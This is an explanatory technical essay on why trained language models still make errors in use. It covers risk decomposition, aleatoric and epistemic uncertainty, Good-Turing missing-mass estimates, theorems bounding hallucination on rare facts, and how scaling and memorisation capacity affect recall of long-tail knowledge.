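# Why trained models keep making errors in open-ended use: changing facts, rare knowledge, unfamiliar tasks and conflicting evidence

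## What is residual error, and where does it come from?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT use one to write their answers. Residual error means the mistakes a model still makes in use after a stated amount of improvement to its training data, size or architecture (the design of the network that does the computing). The amount needs to be stated because a mistake that remains after the training data is doubled may disappear after a hundredfold increase.

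Developers make such a model in two stages. During pretraining they feed a network a very large collection of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. The product is a base model, which approximates the distribution of text from which its training examples came, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe it. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often with the further aim of reducing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. After that the public gets it. Older machine-learning systems usually did one fixed job, such as sorting photographs into categories, and their makers could test them on that job. A chatbot receives whatever people type, and nobody has listed the questions in advance. Here are five that somebody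 might ask:

- What is the capital of France?
- When is a certain village doctor's birthday?
- Who now holds an office that changed hands after the model's training data end?
- What is the best move in a game that someone invented last week?
- How many people died in a disaster on which the reports disagree?

Large models rarely make errors on facts that their training text repeats often, so they are unlikely to get the question about Paris wrong. The other four questions do lead to errors, for different reasons.

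### A finite model with a last day of data

A model has limited parameters, training examples and computing power. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, has about 600 billion parameters, which is still too few to store everything about the world. A base model that perfectly matched the distribution of its training text would make no errors if the text contained none, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this would require a prohibitive amount of training data. Computing power limits models of any size. For example, no amount of training will let a chatbot decrypt a message when doing so is computationally intractable.

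Models can get a fact wrong when it rarely appears in their training data. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Less is probably written about a village doctor than about a published researcher like Kalai. The doctor may have one line in a parish newsletter, or no mention anywhere.

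Training data also have a knowledge cutoff, a date after which they contain little or nothing. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls facts that emerge after this date the "New Tail" and reports that models often give outdated information about them or fail to recognise that anything has changed. A larger collection of text with the same cutoff would not help, because it would still contain no reports of an election held a month later.

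These limits apply to parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights alone, without documents or search.

### Four terms that add up to the error

Statistics offers an exact way to divide the error up. Give a predictor a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its risk, written R, is its average loss, which in this case is just the share of questions it gets wrong. Let R₀ be the risk on questions and answers of the kind and date that supplied the training data, and let R_T be the risk on what people actually ask at some later time T. Now take three predictors. The trained model is f. The best model that the same architecture and size could possibly express is g. The ideal predictor is b (for Bayes), which gives the best possible answer to every question under the distribution at time 0, whatever its form. Then:

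$$R_T(f)=\underbrace{R_0(b)}_{\text{Bayes error}}+\underbrace{R_0(g)-R_0(b)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{R_0(f)-R_0(g)}_{\text{estimation gap}}+\underbrace{R_T(f)-R_0(f)}_{\text{shift}}$$

In the sum, R₀(b), R₀(g) and R₀(f) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave only R_T(f). In an invented example, the ideal predictor errs on 2% of questions, the best model in the family on 5%, the trained model on 14%, and the same model on 20% once it is in use. The terms are then 2, 3, 9 and 6 percentage points.

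The decomposition is standard up to the shift term. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) splits the excess over the Bayes error into estimation error and approximation error in the same way. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares the same three predictors, but its term "approximation uncertainty" refers to the estimation gap, not to approximation error. The shift term needs no theorem because it is just the difference between two risks of the same model.

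The Bayes error is the error that a hypothetical ideal predictor would still make because the question does not determine the answer. Suppose one agency reports 41 deaths and a hospital reports 58. If the true count has varied across cases with reports like these, even the ideal predictor must sometimes give the wrong figure. The doctor's birthday, by contrast, has a Bayes error of zero, because there is one right date and the ideal predictor would give it.

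Kalai and colleagues illustrate the approximation gap with the trigram model, a type dominant in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two words before it. Consider the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after each prompt, and the same is true of "his mind". Any probability it gives to one completion is unavailable to the other, so across the two prompts it errs at least half the time. More training text will not reduce this error, because no trigram model can do better.

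The estimation gap is the distance between the model that training produced and the best one the family contains. Here belongs the doctor's birthday. Some setting of the parameters would output the right date, but training had no way to find it, or saw the date once among billions of other sentences. (There are theorems on how often a model must fail on such facts.)

The shift term covers distribution shift, which is any difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. The world may change, as with the office, or people may ask for something unlike the training examples, as with the new game. It is contested whether data can ever settle unfamiliar cases. The shift term can also be negative. If the training text is full of obscure people and users mostly ask about capitals, the model that erred on 14% of questions at time 0 may err on 8% in use, making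 the shift minus 6 points. The model may still be wrong about the office, but a sum over all questions hides such errors.

More data of the same kind shrink the estimation gap. A larger model widens the family, which shrinks the approximation gap, but *Statistical Learning Theory* gives the standard warning that a richer family tends to have a larger estimation error. For example, extending the trigram model to look further back would let it use the pronoun, but the data it needs would grow exponentially with the number of words it looks at. A better architecture can shrink both gaps by expressing what the old one could not and learning it from fewer examples.

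Hüllermeier and Waegeman think neural networks are so flexible that the best model in the family can be treated as nearly ideal, in which case most of the error would come from the estimation gap. In practice, this slightly overrates the networks. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while the related model R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error more to the model than to the data.

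None of these improvements reduces the Bayes error. Whether they reduce the error from shift depends on the case. The office example requires newer text, which amounts to moving time 0 forward. The game example may not require new facts. If the user types in the rules, they determine the best move, and a model that reasoned well enough could find it.

### Three things people mean by "residual"

"Residual" error, like "irreducible" or "inevitable" error, can mean three things. Sometimes it is error that nobody could avoid given the evidence, as with the death toll if the conflicting reports are all there is. Sometimes it is error that could be removed in principle, but only with more resources than anyone will commit. A big enough model could learn a doctor's birthday that appears once in the training text if it were trained on that page enough times, but there are millions of such doctors.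 And sometimes the needed information was not in the data, as with the office, so a bigger model or more training on the same data would not help, but one new document would.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a small example to separate the last two meanings. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training examples come from a setting where the labels are fair coin flips, independent of the bit. The model is then asked about a second setting, where the label equals the bit. Even a billion training examples would provide no information about the bit, but a single observation from the second setting would reveal it.

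Young then lets a small fraction η of the training examples come from the useful place, with somewhat noisy labels. More data now help, but the number of examples needed grows as 1/η. If one example in a million is useful, half a million examples still leave at least a quarter of the original uncertainty. As useful examples get rarer, removing the error goes from requiring too much data to being impossible, which is one reason people confuse the two. Real text is richer than this toy model. Old articles usually contain some hint about who might win the next election, but once a model has used those hints, it needs news of the result to reduce its error further.

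Much disagreement comes from mixing up these meanings. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in chatbots, treat it as a recent finding that wrong outputs can't be fully prevented. Kalai and colleagues respond to claims like this by arguing that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program with a database of questions and a calculator, which answers what it can and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it can't answer anything else, such as a question about the doctor's birthday. Whether that program has any residual error depends on whether declining to answer counts as an error, and the two sides differ mainly because they use different loss functions.

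### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers often describe this in terms of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains after using all the information in the question and the available evidence. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, and getting that information would remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word, which is epistemic.

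Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the available evidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of objects that overlap when only one feature is measured, so some cases cannot be classified with certainty. Measuring a second feature separates the classes. The remaining uncertainty is epistemic because it concerns where the boundary lies, which a model can learn. Similarly, uncertainty about the death toll is aleatoric for a reader who has only the two reports, but epistemic for one who can check the burial register.

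A chatbot can get new evidence during a conversation. For example, if a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the question has several right answers. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries contain ambiguities of this sort. No amount of training would remove the uncertainty in the Harry Potter question, but if the model can ask which country the user means, the user's reply will remove it.

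Kirchhof and colleagues go further and argue that the popular definitions contradict each other. One school calls the trigram model's errors aleatoric because no amount of data would remove them within that family of models. Another disagrees because a richer family would remove them. Strictly, they are neither, since the prompt contains the missing pronoun but the model cannot use it. The two uncertainties are also hard to measure separately. In experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues report, separate estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) attribute the confusion to using two words for more than two quantities, including the noise in the data, the spread of the model's beliefs and the model's accuracy.

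These complaints are fair, but they are only reasons to avoid using the terms loosely. Even Kirchhof and colleagues would keep "aleatoric" and "epistemic", as long as writers define them and state their purpose. In practice, this means specifying what evidence is available. The same uncertainty is aleatoric if the model has only these two reports, but epistemic if it is allowed to search for more.

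A model can have either kind of uncertainty and still be well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it tends to scale their probabilities up or down when doing so would improve their score. OpenAI's plots for its model GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before post-training and worse calibration after it.

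But a model can be calibrated and still have no information about the right answer. One that gives every date a probability of 1 in 365 is calibrated on birthdays, but if it must name a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Young makes the same point about the hidden bit, where a predictor that answers "fifty-fifty" passes every calibration test and recalibrating it won't bring it closer to the answer.

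When a fact changes, such as who holds an office, a model may give the outdated answer without being uncertain. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives the usual measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from a single sum, which also contains a bias term measuring how far the model's average prediction lies from the truth. We can compute the two uncertainties from the model alone, but we need to know the truth to compute the bias. A model whose training text named the same office-holder ten thousand times can score close to zero on both measures of uncertainty and still name that person after someone else has taken office.

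## Must a model err on facts its training data barely cover?

If the training text doesn't include a village doctor's birthday, the model can only guess or decline to answer. How often this happens depends on how much is missing from the training text, which we can estimate simply from the text itself.

### Counting what a sample has missed

Suppose a training set consists of ten sentences drawn at random from a much larger source, each giving somebody's birthday. Four are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and there is one each about a doctor, a baker and a postman. A method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 estimates the chance that the next sentence from this source will be about somebody new. It divides the number of people who appear exactly once by the number of sentences, which gives 3/10 here.

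To see why this works, suppose we remove each sentence in turn and check whether its person appears in the other nine. Einstein and Curie always do, but the doctor, the baker and the postman don't, so three times out of ten the removed sentence is about somebody who doesn't appear in the others. The missing mass is the probability that the next sentence drawn will be about somebody not yet in the sample. Because the check compares each sentence with nine others instead of ten, the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/N for a sample of N sentences.

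The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, states how far off the estimate can be in a single sample. Write M for the missing mass and GT for the Good-Turing estimate. For any source whatever, with probability at least 1 − γ,

$$|M-\mathrm{GT}|\le \frac{1}{N}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

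With ten sentences and γ = 5%, the right-hand side is about 1.7, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. With a million sentences it is about 0.005, so the estimate is accurate to within about half a percentage point.

### Why calibration leads to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that under certain conditions a model generates falsehoods at about the rate of the missing mass. They studied an idealised case in which the training documents are independent draws from one fixed source, contain no false statements and state at most one fact each, and the model generates text without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which café last Tuesday. They cannot be worked out from a rule, as 572 < 120,523 can.

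The argument depends mainly on two more assumptions, which Das and Srivastava (2026) set out in *Innovation*. The first, sparsity, is that true statements are few compared with plausible false ones. The second, "regular facts", is that, given the training data, every statement absent from them is equally likely to be true, so the model has no basis for preferring one unseen statement to another.

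Calibration here concerns how often text states things, which is different from how often a model's answers are right. Sort all possible statements into groups to which the model gives equal probability. The model is calibrated if its total probability for each group matches the group's share of the source, and miscalibration measures the mismatch. If all unseen statements also have the same expected frequency, then with probability at least 99%

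$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where n is the number of documents and the first term on the right is Turing's estimate. For large training sets and facts with very many false alternatives, the last two terms are tiny.

Suppose the missing mass is 30%. A calibrated model must then give at least 30% of its probability to the groups that contain the unseen truths. It can't distinguish these truths from unseen falsehoods, so it spreads the probability over both. Nearly all members of these groups are false, so nearly all of the 30% goes to falsehoods.

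Kalai and Vempala apply this to two kinds of facts. If half of all posts about people's lunches state something that appears only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it writes about. Few titles of articles and books should appear just once, however, because their authors advertise them on web pages, in CVs and in other articles. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why models have often invented references. In the journal version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. The missing mass sets only a minimum error rate, and a weak model's error rate can be much higher.

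### From writing answers to judging them

The 2024 result does not include prompts or allow "I don't know" as an answer. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025 by comparing the task of generating an answer with that of judging one. In their Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier receives a prompt and a response and must label the response valid or wrong. Half of the test cases are valid pairs from the training source, and the other half combine a prompt with a random wrong response.

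Any language model can serve as such a classifier. It accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong responses (the smallest such number, if prompts differ). For birthdays the threshold is 1/364. Theorem 1 then states that

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{\max_c|V_c|}{\min_c|E_c|}-\delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates a wrong response, and err_iiv is the classifier's rate of mistakes. V_c is the set of valid responses to prompt c, and E_c is the set of wrong ones. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the responses above the threshold and their actual share of the source.

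The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier errs by accepting wrong dates. Each wrong date for a person makes up 1/728 of the test cases about that person, because the 364 wrong dates split half of those cases equally. The model generates each accepted wrong date with probability above 1/364, so above the threshold the model errs at least twice as often as the classifier.

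Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid responses that it rejects. If these make up 30% of the source, they add 15 percentage points to its error rate, since genuine pairs are only half of its test. The model must also put about 30% of its probability below the threshold, give or take δ. At most two valid responses per person can fall there, the right date and "I don't know", each with a probability of at most 1/364. The rest of the probability below the threshold goes to wrong dates, so the model's error rate is again about double the classifier's.

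The theorem's bound is close to the true error rate for a model with no information about a person. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all and gets half its cases wrong. If the source always gives a date, δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

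### Why training keeps δ small

The bound is worth little if δ is large, but pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a piece of training text x. Let a be the share of the source that lies above the threshold and â the total probability that the model puts there. Now multiply all the model's probabilities above the threshold by a factor s and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. Up to a constant, the loss becomes

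$$\mathcal L(s)=-a\ln s+\ln(1-\hat a+s\hat a)$$

and its slope at s = 1 is â − a. The size of that slope is exactly δ.

If the model puts 70% above the threshold and the source puts only 60% there, the slope is 0.1, and turning s down a little will reduce the loss. At a minimum of the loss, no such adjustment can help, so δ is zero. This requires a network flexible enough to make the adjustment and training that gets close to a minimum. It also applies only to training on this loss. Post-training often uses other objectives, and the argument does not show that δ stays small afterward.

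### The bound for birthdays

Getting a number from Theorem 1 requires knowing how badly the classifier must do. Kalai and colleagues calculate this for a setting they call Arbitrary Facts. Each prompt has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so learning a thousand birthdays gives no hint about the next. The source gives the right answer with some probability that depends on the prompt, and otherwise gives "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts with exactly one answer in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples.

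Theorem 2 states that any training algorithm will, with probability at least 99%, produce a model with

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Training cannot depend on answers that are absent from the training data, so the proof in the supplement treats those answers as if they were chosen at random after training. If the classifier accepts 40% of the dates for an unseen person, it rejects the right date with probability 60% and accepts a random wrong one with probability 40%, for an average error rate of 50%. The average is the same whatever share it accepts, so the classifier does no better than chance on unseen facts. Doubling the amount these errors add to its overall error rate gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

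A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 0.0055. With a singleton rate of 0.2, the bound depends on N as follows.

| Training examples N | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | about 0.18 − δ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | about 0.08 − δ |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | below zero, so no information |

The bounds for small N are weak because the proof uses generous constants, and they do not mean that models trained on less data are more accurate. Theorem 2 also gives an upper bound, which shows that a calibrated model need not err much more often than the lower bound requires. One algorithm memorises every answer it has seen. For other prompts, it says "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. With a hundred million examples and the same singleton rate, it errs at most 20.1% of the time.

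That algorithm also shows why adding honest admissions of ignorance to the training text is not enough. People write "I don't know" when they don't know something. A calibrated model reproduces how often they do so, but that frequency is unrelated to which birthdays are missing from the model's own training data.

The singleton rate is the number of people who appear exactly once divided by the number of sentences. Kalai and colleagues explain it by supposing that 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, which is easy to misread as a share of people. In the sample of ten sentences, three of the five people appear once, so the share of people is 60% but the singleton rate is 30%. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this assumption fails. There will be more if users ask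 more often about obscure people, but fewer if they ask mainly about Einstein.

### How slowly the missing mass falls

Would more data solve this? Not quickly, if a few facts come up constantly and a great many almost never. Suppose the fact of rank i has probability pᵢ = C·i^(−α), with α above 1 so that the probabilities have a finite sum. A fact remains unseen after N independent draws with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N, so the expected missing mass is

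$$M_N=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N\approx\sum_i p_i\,e^{-Np_i}$$

Facts with a probability well above 1/N have almost certainly turned up, and those well below it mostly have not. The dividing rank k is where C·k^(−α) = 1/N, which gives k = (CN)^(1/α). Adding up everything beyond it gives

$$\int_k^\infty C\,x^{-\alpha}\,dx=\frac{C\,k^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha-1}\ \propto\ N^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$$

Facts near the dividing rank change the constant but leave the exponent alone.

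At α = 2, the missing mass falls as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times the data. At α = 1.24, a measured value, it falls only as about 1/N^0.19. Ten times the data then removes 36% of the missing mass, and halving it takes about 36 times the data. At α = 1.1, halving it takes about 2,000 times the data.

Kalai and Vempala mention that under power laws a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. The missing mass can still fall, because this is again a fraction of people, not of sentences. In the derivation above the fraction is 1/α, so at α = 1.24 about 81% of the people in the data would appear only once at any dataset size, while the sentences about them would make up a shrinking share of the total as the dataset grew.

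The derivation assumes an unbounded list of facts. If the list is finite, the missing mass falls exponentially once N is large enough that even the rarest fact is likely to appear. The birthdays of people now alive form a finite but very long list. The derivation also assumes that new data come from the same source as the old. A country's civil register would add millions of birthdays at once, including the doctor's, without adding 36 times as much text about Einstein.

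### Giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava show that dropping the calibration condition from these theorems is not enough to avoid hallucination. They replace calibration with a simpler property, innovation, which is the probability that a model puts on statements not in its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data in this framework contain only truths. Conversely, all |U| unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and at most K statements are true, so any unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|. A model that innovates therefore hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

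They also give a lower bound on the error rate for unseen statements. If one in a thousand unseen statements is true, then with 95% probability, at least 98% of the probability the model assigns to unseen statements goes to false ones. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. Kalai and Vempala had to assume equal expected frequencies to get a bound that didn't. Without that assumption, their bound told us nothing about very large corpora, which left open the possibility that enough text would remove the problem.

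A further theorem gives a much weaker bound that is nearly certain to hold. With probability at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, and if it concentrates on a few, those are probably false too. With a million true facts, however, the bound is only about a millionth of the innovation rate.

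I would not take "innovation" here in its usual sense. In this framework, a fact is anything the source has some probability of stating, and the assumption of regular facts rules out inference from the start. A model that has learned addition can correctly state a sum that appears nowhere in its training data, which is innovation without hallucination. Das and Srivastava mention a relaxed version in which some unseen statements are more likely than others, though its bounds are weaker.

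Their experiment goes slightly beyond the assumptions. They trained simple models on 2,350 short customer reviews to predict each word from the one to six words before it, then measured how often the output was not in the training set (the innovation rate). Four language models judged whether each output could be a review, and human judges did the same for about 900 outputs. The rate of rejected outputs closely tracked the innovation rate. The judges rejected text that did not read like a review, so the experiment has little bearing on false birthdays.

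### Experiments with facts that appear once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on statements that are either true or false. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The statements were records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model learned from 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 of its own. By making some records much more common than others, they could set the share that appeared exactly once in the training data to any value from 0% to 100%.

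As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows the rate to end well below 100% because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of singletons.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models worse calibrated by counting some of the training examples twice. With 5,000 training records, giving extra weight to 312 of them halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Doubling every record had no effect, because the proportions stayed the same. Miao and Kearns think the extra copies shift probability towards facts the model has learned well and away from the uncertain tail, which in Das and Srivastava's terms means the model innovates less.

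A more realistic test used 10,000 synthetic biographies, each with seven attributes such as birth date, home town and employer, to fine-tune four small pretrained language models. In one run with T5-small, 27.65% of the facts appeared only once in the training data. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training cut hallucination by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. Without the repetition, hallucination would have stayed high but accuracy would have kept improving slowly, so the method gives up some accuracy.

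The 40% reduction doesn't carry over to every kind of model. In two versions of GPT-2, whose architecture is closer to that of today's chatbots, the same late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it, but only by 8–10%, and doing both had little or no effect in any of the four models. The initials and affiliations of the paper's two reviewers also match those of Kalai and Vempala, so this was not a wholly independent check on the theory. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that developers should always follow the common practice of removing duplicates from training text, which turns repeated facts into singletons.

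### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala warned against drawing this conclusion from their theorem, since post-training can reduce hallucination while worsening calibration. Kalai and colleagues likewise limit the claim to base models, and their theorem shows why the lower bound does not constrain a lookup table that otherwise outputs "I don't know". Suppose the source always gives a date, and a model answers every birthday question with "I don't know". That response is the only one above the threshold. The model gives it a probability of 1 and the source gives it 0, so δ = 1 and the lower bound is negative.

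The journal version concludes that aligned models should be poorly calibrated, in the sense that they no longer imitate how often people state dates. Any probabilities such a model reports for its answers can still match how often those answers are right. Assistants may not actually behave this way, and Kalai and colleagues blame tests that reward guessing for much of the hallucination that remains.

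Xu and colleagues (2024) use computability theory to argue that errors are inevitable, and their argument doesn't depend on rare facts. They use a diagonal construction, which lists all the models that a given procedure could ever produce, numbers the questions, and defines a "truth" whose answer to question n differs from the answers of the first n models. Every model on the list is then wrong about infinitely many questions, however much data it was trained on.

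The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish how often anyone will ask those questions. Suzuki and colleagues (2025) reply that such errors can be made statistically negligible. In a simple version of their argument, some finite list covers at least 99.9% of what people ask, given any fixed distribution of questions. A table with the right answers to that list would still fail on infinitely many questions, but those make up at most 0.1% of the ones people ask.

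I think the reply refutes the claim that computability explains the errors people actually see. Removing those errors would still take a lot of work, because somebody has to find the right answers for the table. With the power law above and α = 1.24, halving the share of questions that the table misses takes about 18 times as many entries.

The lookup table also avoids error by leaving almost everything out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied whether a program can do better when it sees only valid examples from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its mistakes. Work from the 1960s had shown that such a program may never be able to identify the language, but Das and Srivastava report that Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved it can reach a point after which everything new it generates is valid. Languages have structure that arbitrary facts lack, so this proof is consistent with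 the result on innovation.

Kalai and colleagues summarise this work, together with later results by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either generate some invalid outputs or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. For example, suppose that either every whole number is valid or all but one are, and that a program sees valid numbers one at a time. If it always names a larger number than before, it will make at most one mistake, but it will skip many valid numbers. To cover them all, it must decide whether to include numbers it has not yet seen, such as 17, which may be the exception or may just appear later. If 17 is the exception, no quantity of valid examples will reveal this, but a single correction would.

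## Do larger models and more data fix rare knowledge?

The missing mass counts facts that never appear in the training text. Models also make errors on facts that only a few training documents mention. Larger models make fewer of these errors, but each further gain takes a much bigger increase in size. The largest models seem to have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that researchers have tested, and most of their remaining errors on these facts come from failing to recall them.

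### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how many training documents could have taught a model the answer to each question. They used entity linking, in which a program finds names in text and matches them to entries in a database, on 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, because when they read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

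BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained about ten relevant documents, and over 55% when it contained about 10,000. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. Both versions did badly on questions with few relevant documents, so removing those documents made little difference. The experiment is good evidence that training on relevant documents causes a model to learn the answers, but it doesn't show how much a few extra documents would help with a rare fact.

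"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" found that accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that trend, the paper estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, about six million times as many as BLOOM has. (Its introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵.) More data also seemed unlikely to help much. Five times as much text usually brought only small gains, and separately collected datasets tended to cover the same facts, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their counts of relevant documents.

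Later work has also found a straight-line relationship between accuracy and the logarithm of model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 factual questions. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The forecast of 10¹⁸ parameters looks less reliable. Nobody has built a model close to that size, yet *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could recall about 60% of facts from little-visited Wikipedia pages, and nearly 80% if it reasoned first. The two tests define rarity differently, so this doesn't directly refute the forecast. But BLOOM's line came from one family of models trained for about one pass over their text, and it predicted other models' performance poorly.

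### How much a network can hold

A birthday is one of 365 possibilities, so storing it takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts such as birthdays and calculated how many bits each model had learned. They found a limit of 2 bits per parameter, even when they compressed each parameter to 8 bits. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their models memorised individual examples and began to learn general patterns instead only after reaching capacity.

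DeepSeek-V3 has more than enough parameters, in theory, to store a rare fact such as a village doctor's birthday. At 2 bits per parameter, the birthdays of 8 billion people would take about 34 billion parameters, not counting what the model needs to tell the people apart. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 20 times as many. A whole synthetic biography in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) contains about 47.6 bits, excluding the name, so DeepSeek-V3 could in theory hold about 28 billion such biographies.

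Getting facts into a model is harder than making room for them. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, point out that Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per parameter only by showing the model each fact 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, they got 1 bit per parameter. A line in a parish newsletter gets one exposure each time training passes through the text. Showing a model one fact about every living person, such as their birthday, 100 times in 15-word sentences would take 12 trillion words.

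Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated capacity by training for too short a time. They trained tiny networks on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest network that could reproduce them all. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts.

The network's embedding table, which has a row of numbers for every person, place or relation it must handle, also grew with the dataset, so the extra capacity did not come from a slightly wider network alone. If the number of rows is proportional to the number of facts N, the table grows as N log N. The information in N random facts grows at the same rate, so the bits stored per parameter stay roughly constant.

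### Why rare facts lose out to common ones

Networks represent facts as directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. If all the directions were at right angles to each other, the network could read one fact without interference from the others. But a space with 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 such directions, and there are far more facts than that. Networks therefore use directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 1% for 10,000 dimensions.

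Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, build a simple account of recall on this. When the network looks up fact i, it reads out

$$r_i=\langle v_i,v_i\rangle+\sum_{j\neq i}\langle v_i,v_j\rangle$$

where the first term is the fact's own signal and the sum is interference from all the others. Smith and colleagues assume that the signal gets stronger the more often the training text mentions the fact, and that recall succeeds when the signal exceeds about 1/√N.

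Suppose that the fact of rank k has a frequency proportional to k^(−α), and that signal strength is proportional to frequency. Recall then works for every fact down to a rank k* that satisfies

$$k^{*}\propto N^{1/(2\alpha)}$$

They measured α as 1.24 on the concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, which is the value used above for the missing mass. The exponent is then about 0.40, so ten times as many dimensions would reach only 2.5 times as far down the list. Smith and colleagues offer this as a motivation for their statistics, not as a proof, since the total interference also depends on how many other facts compete and how strong they are.

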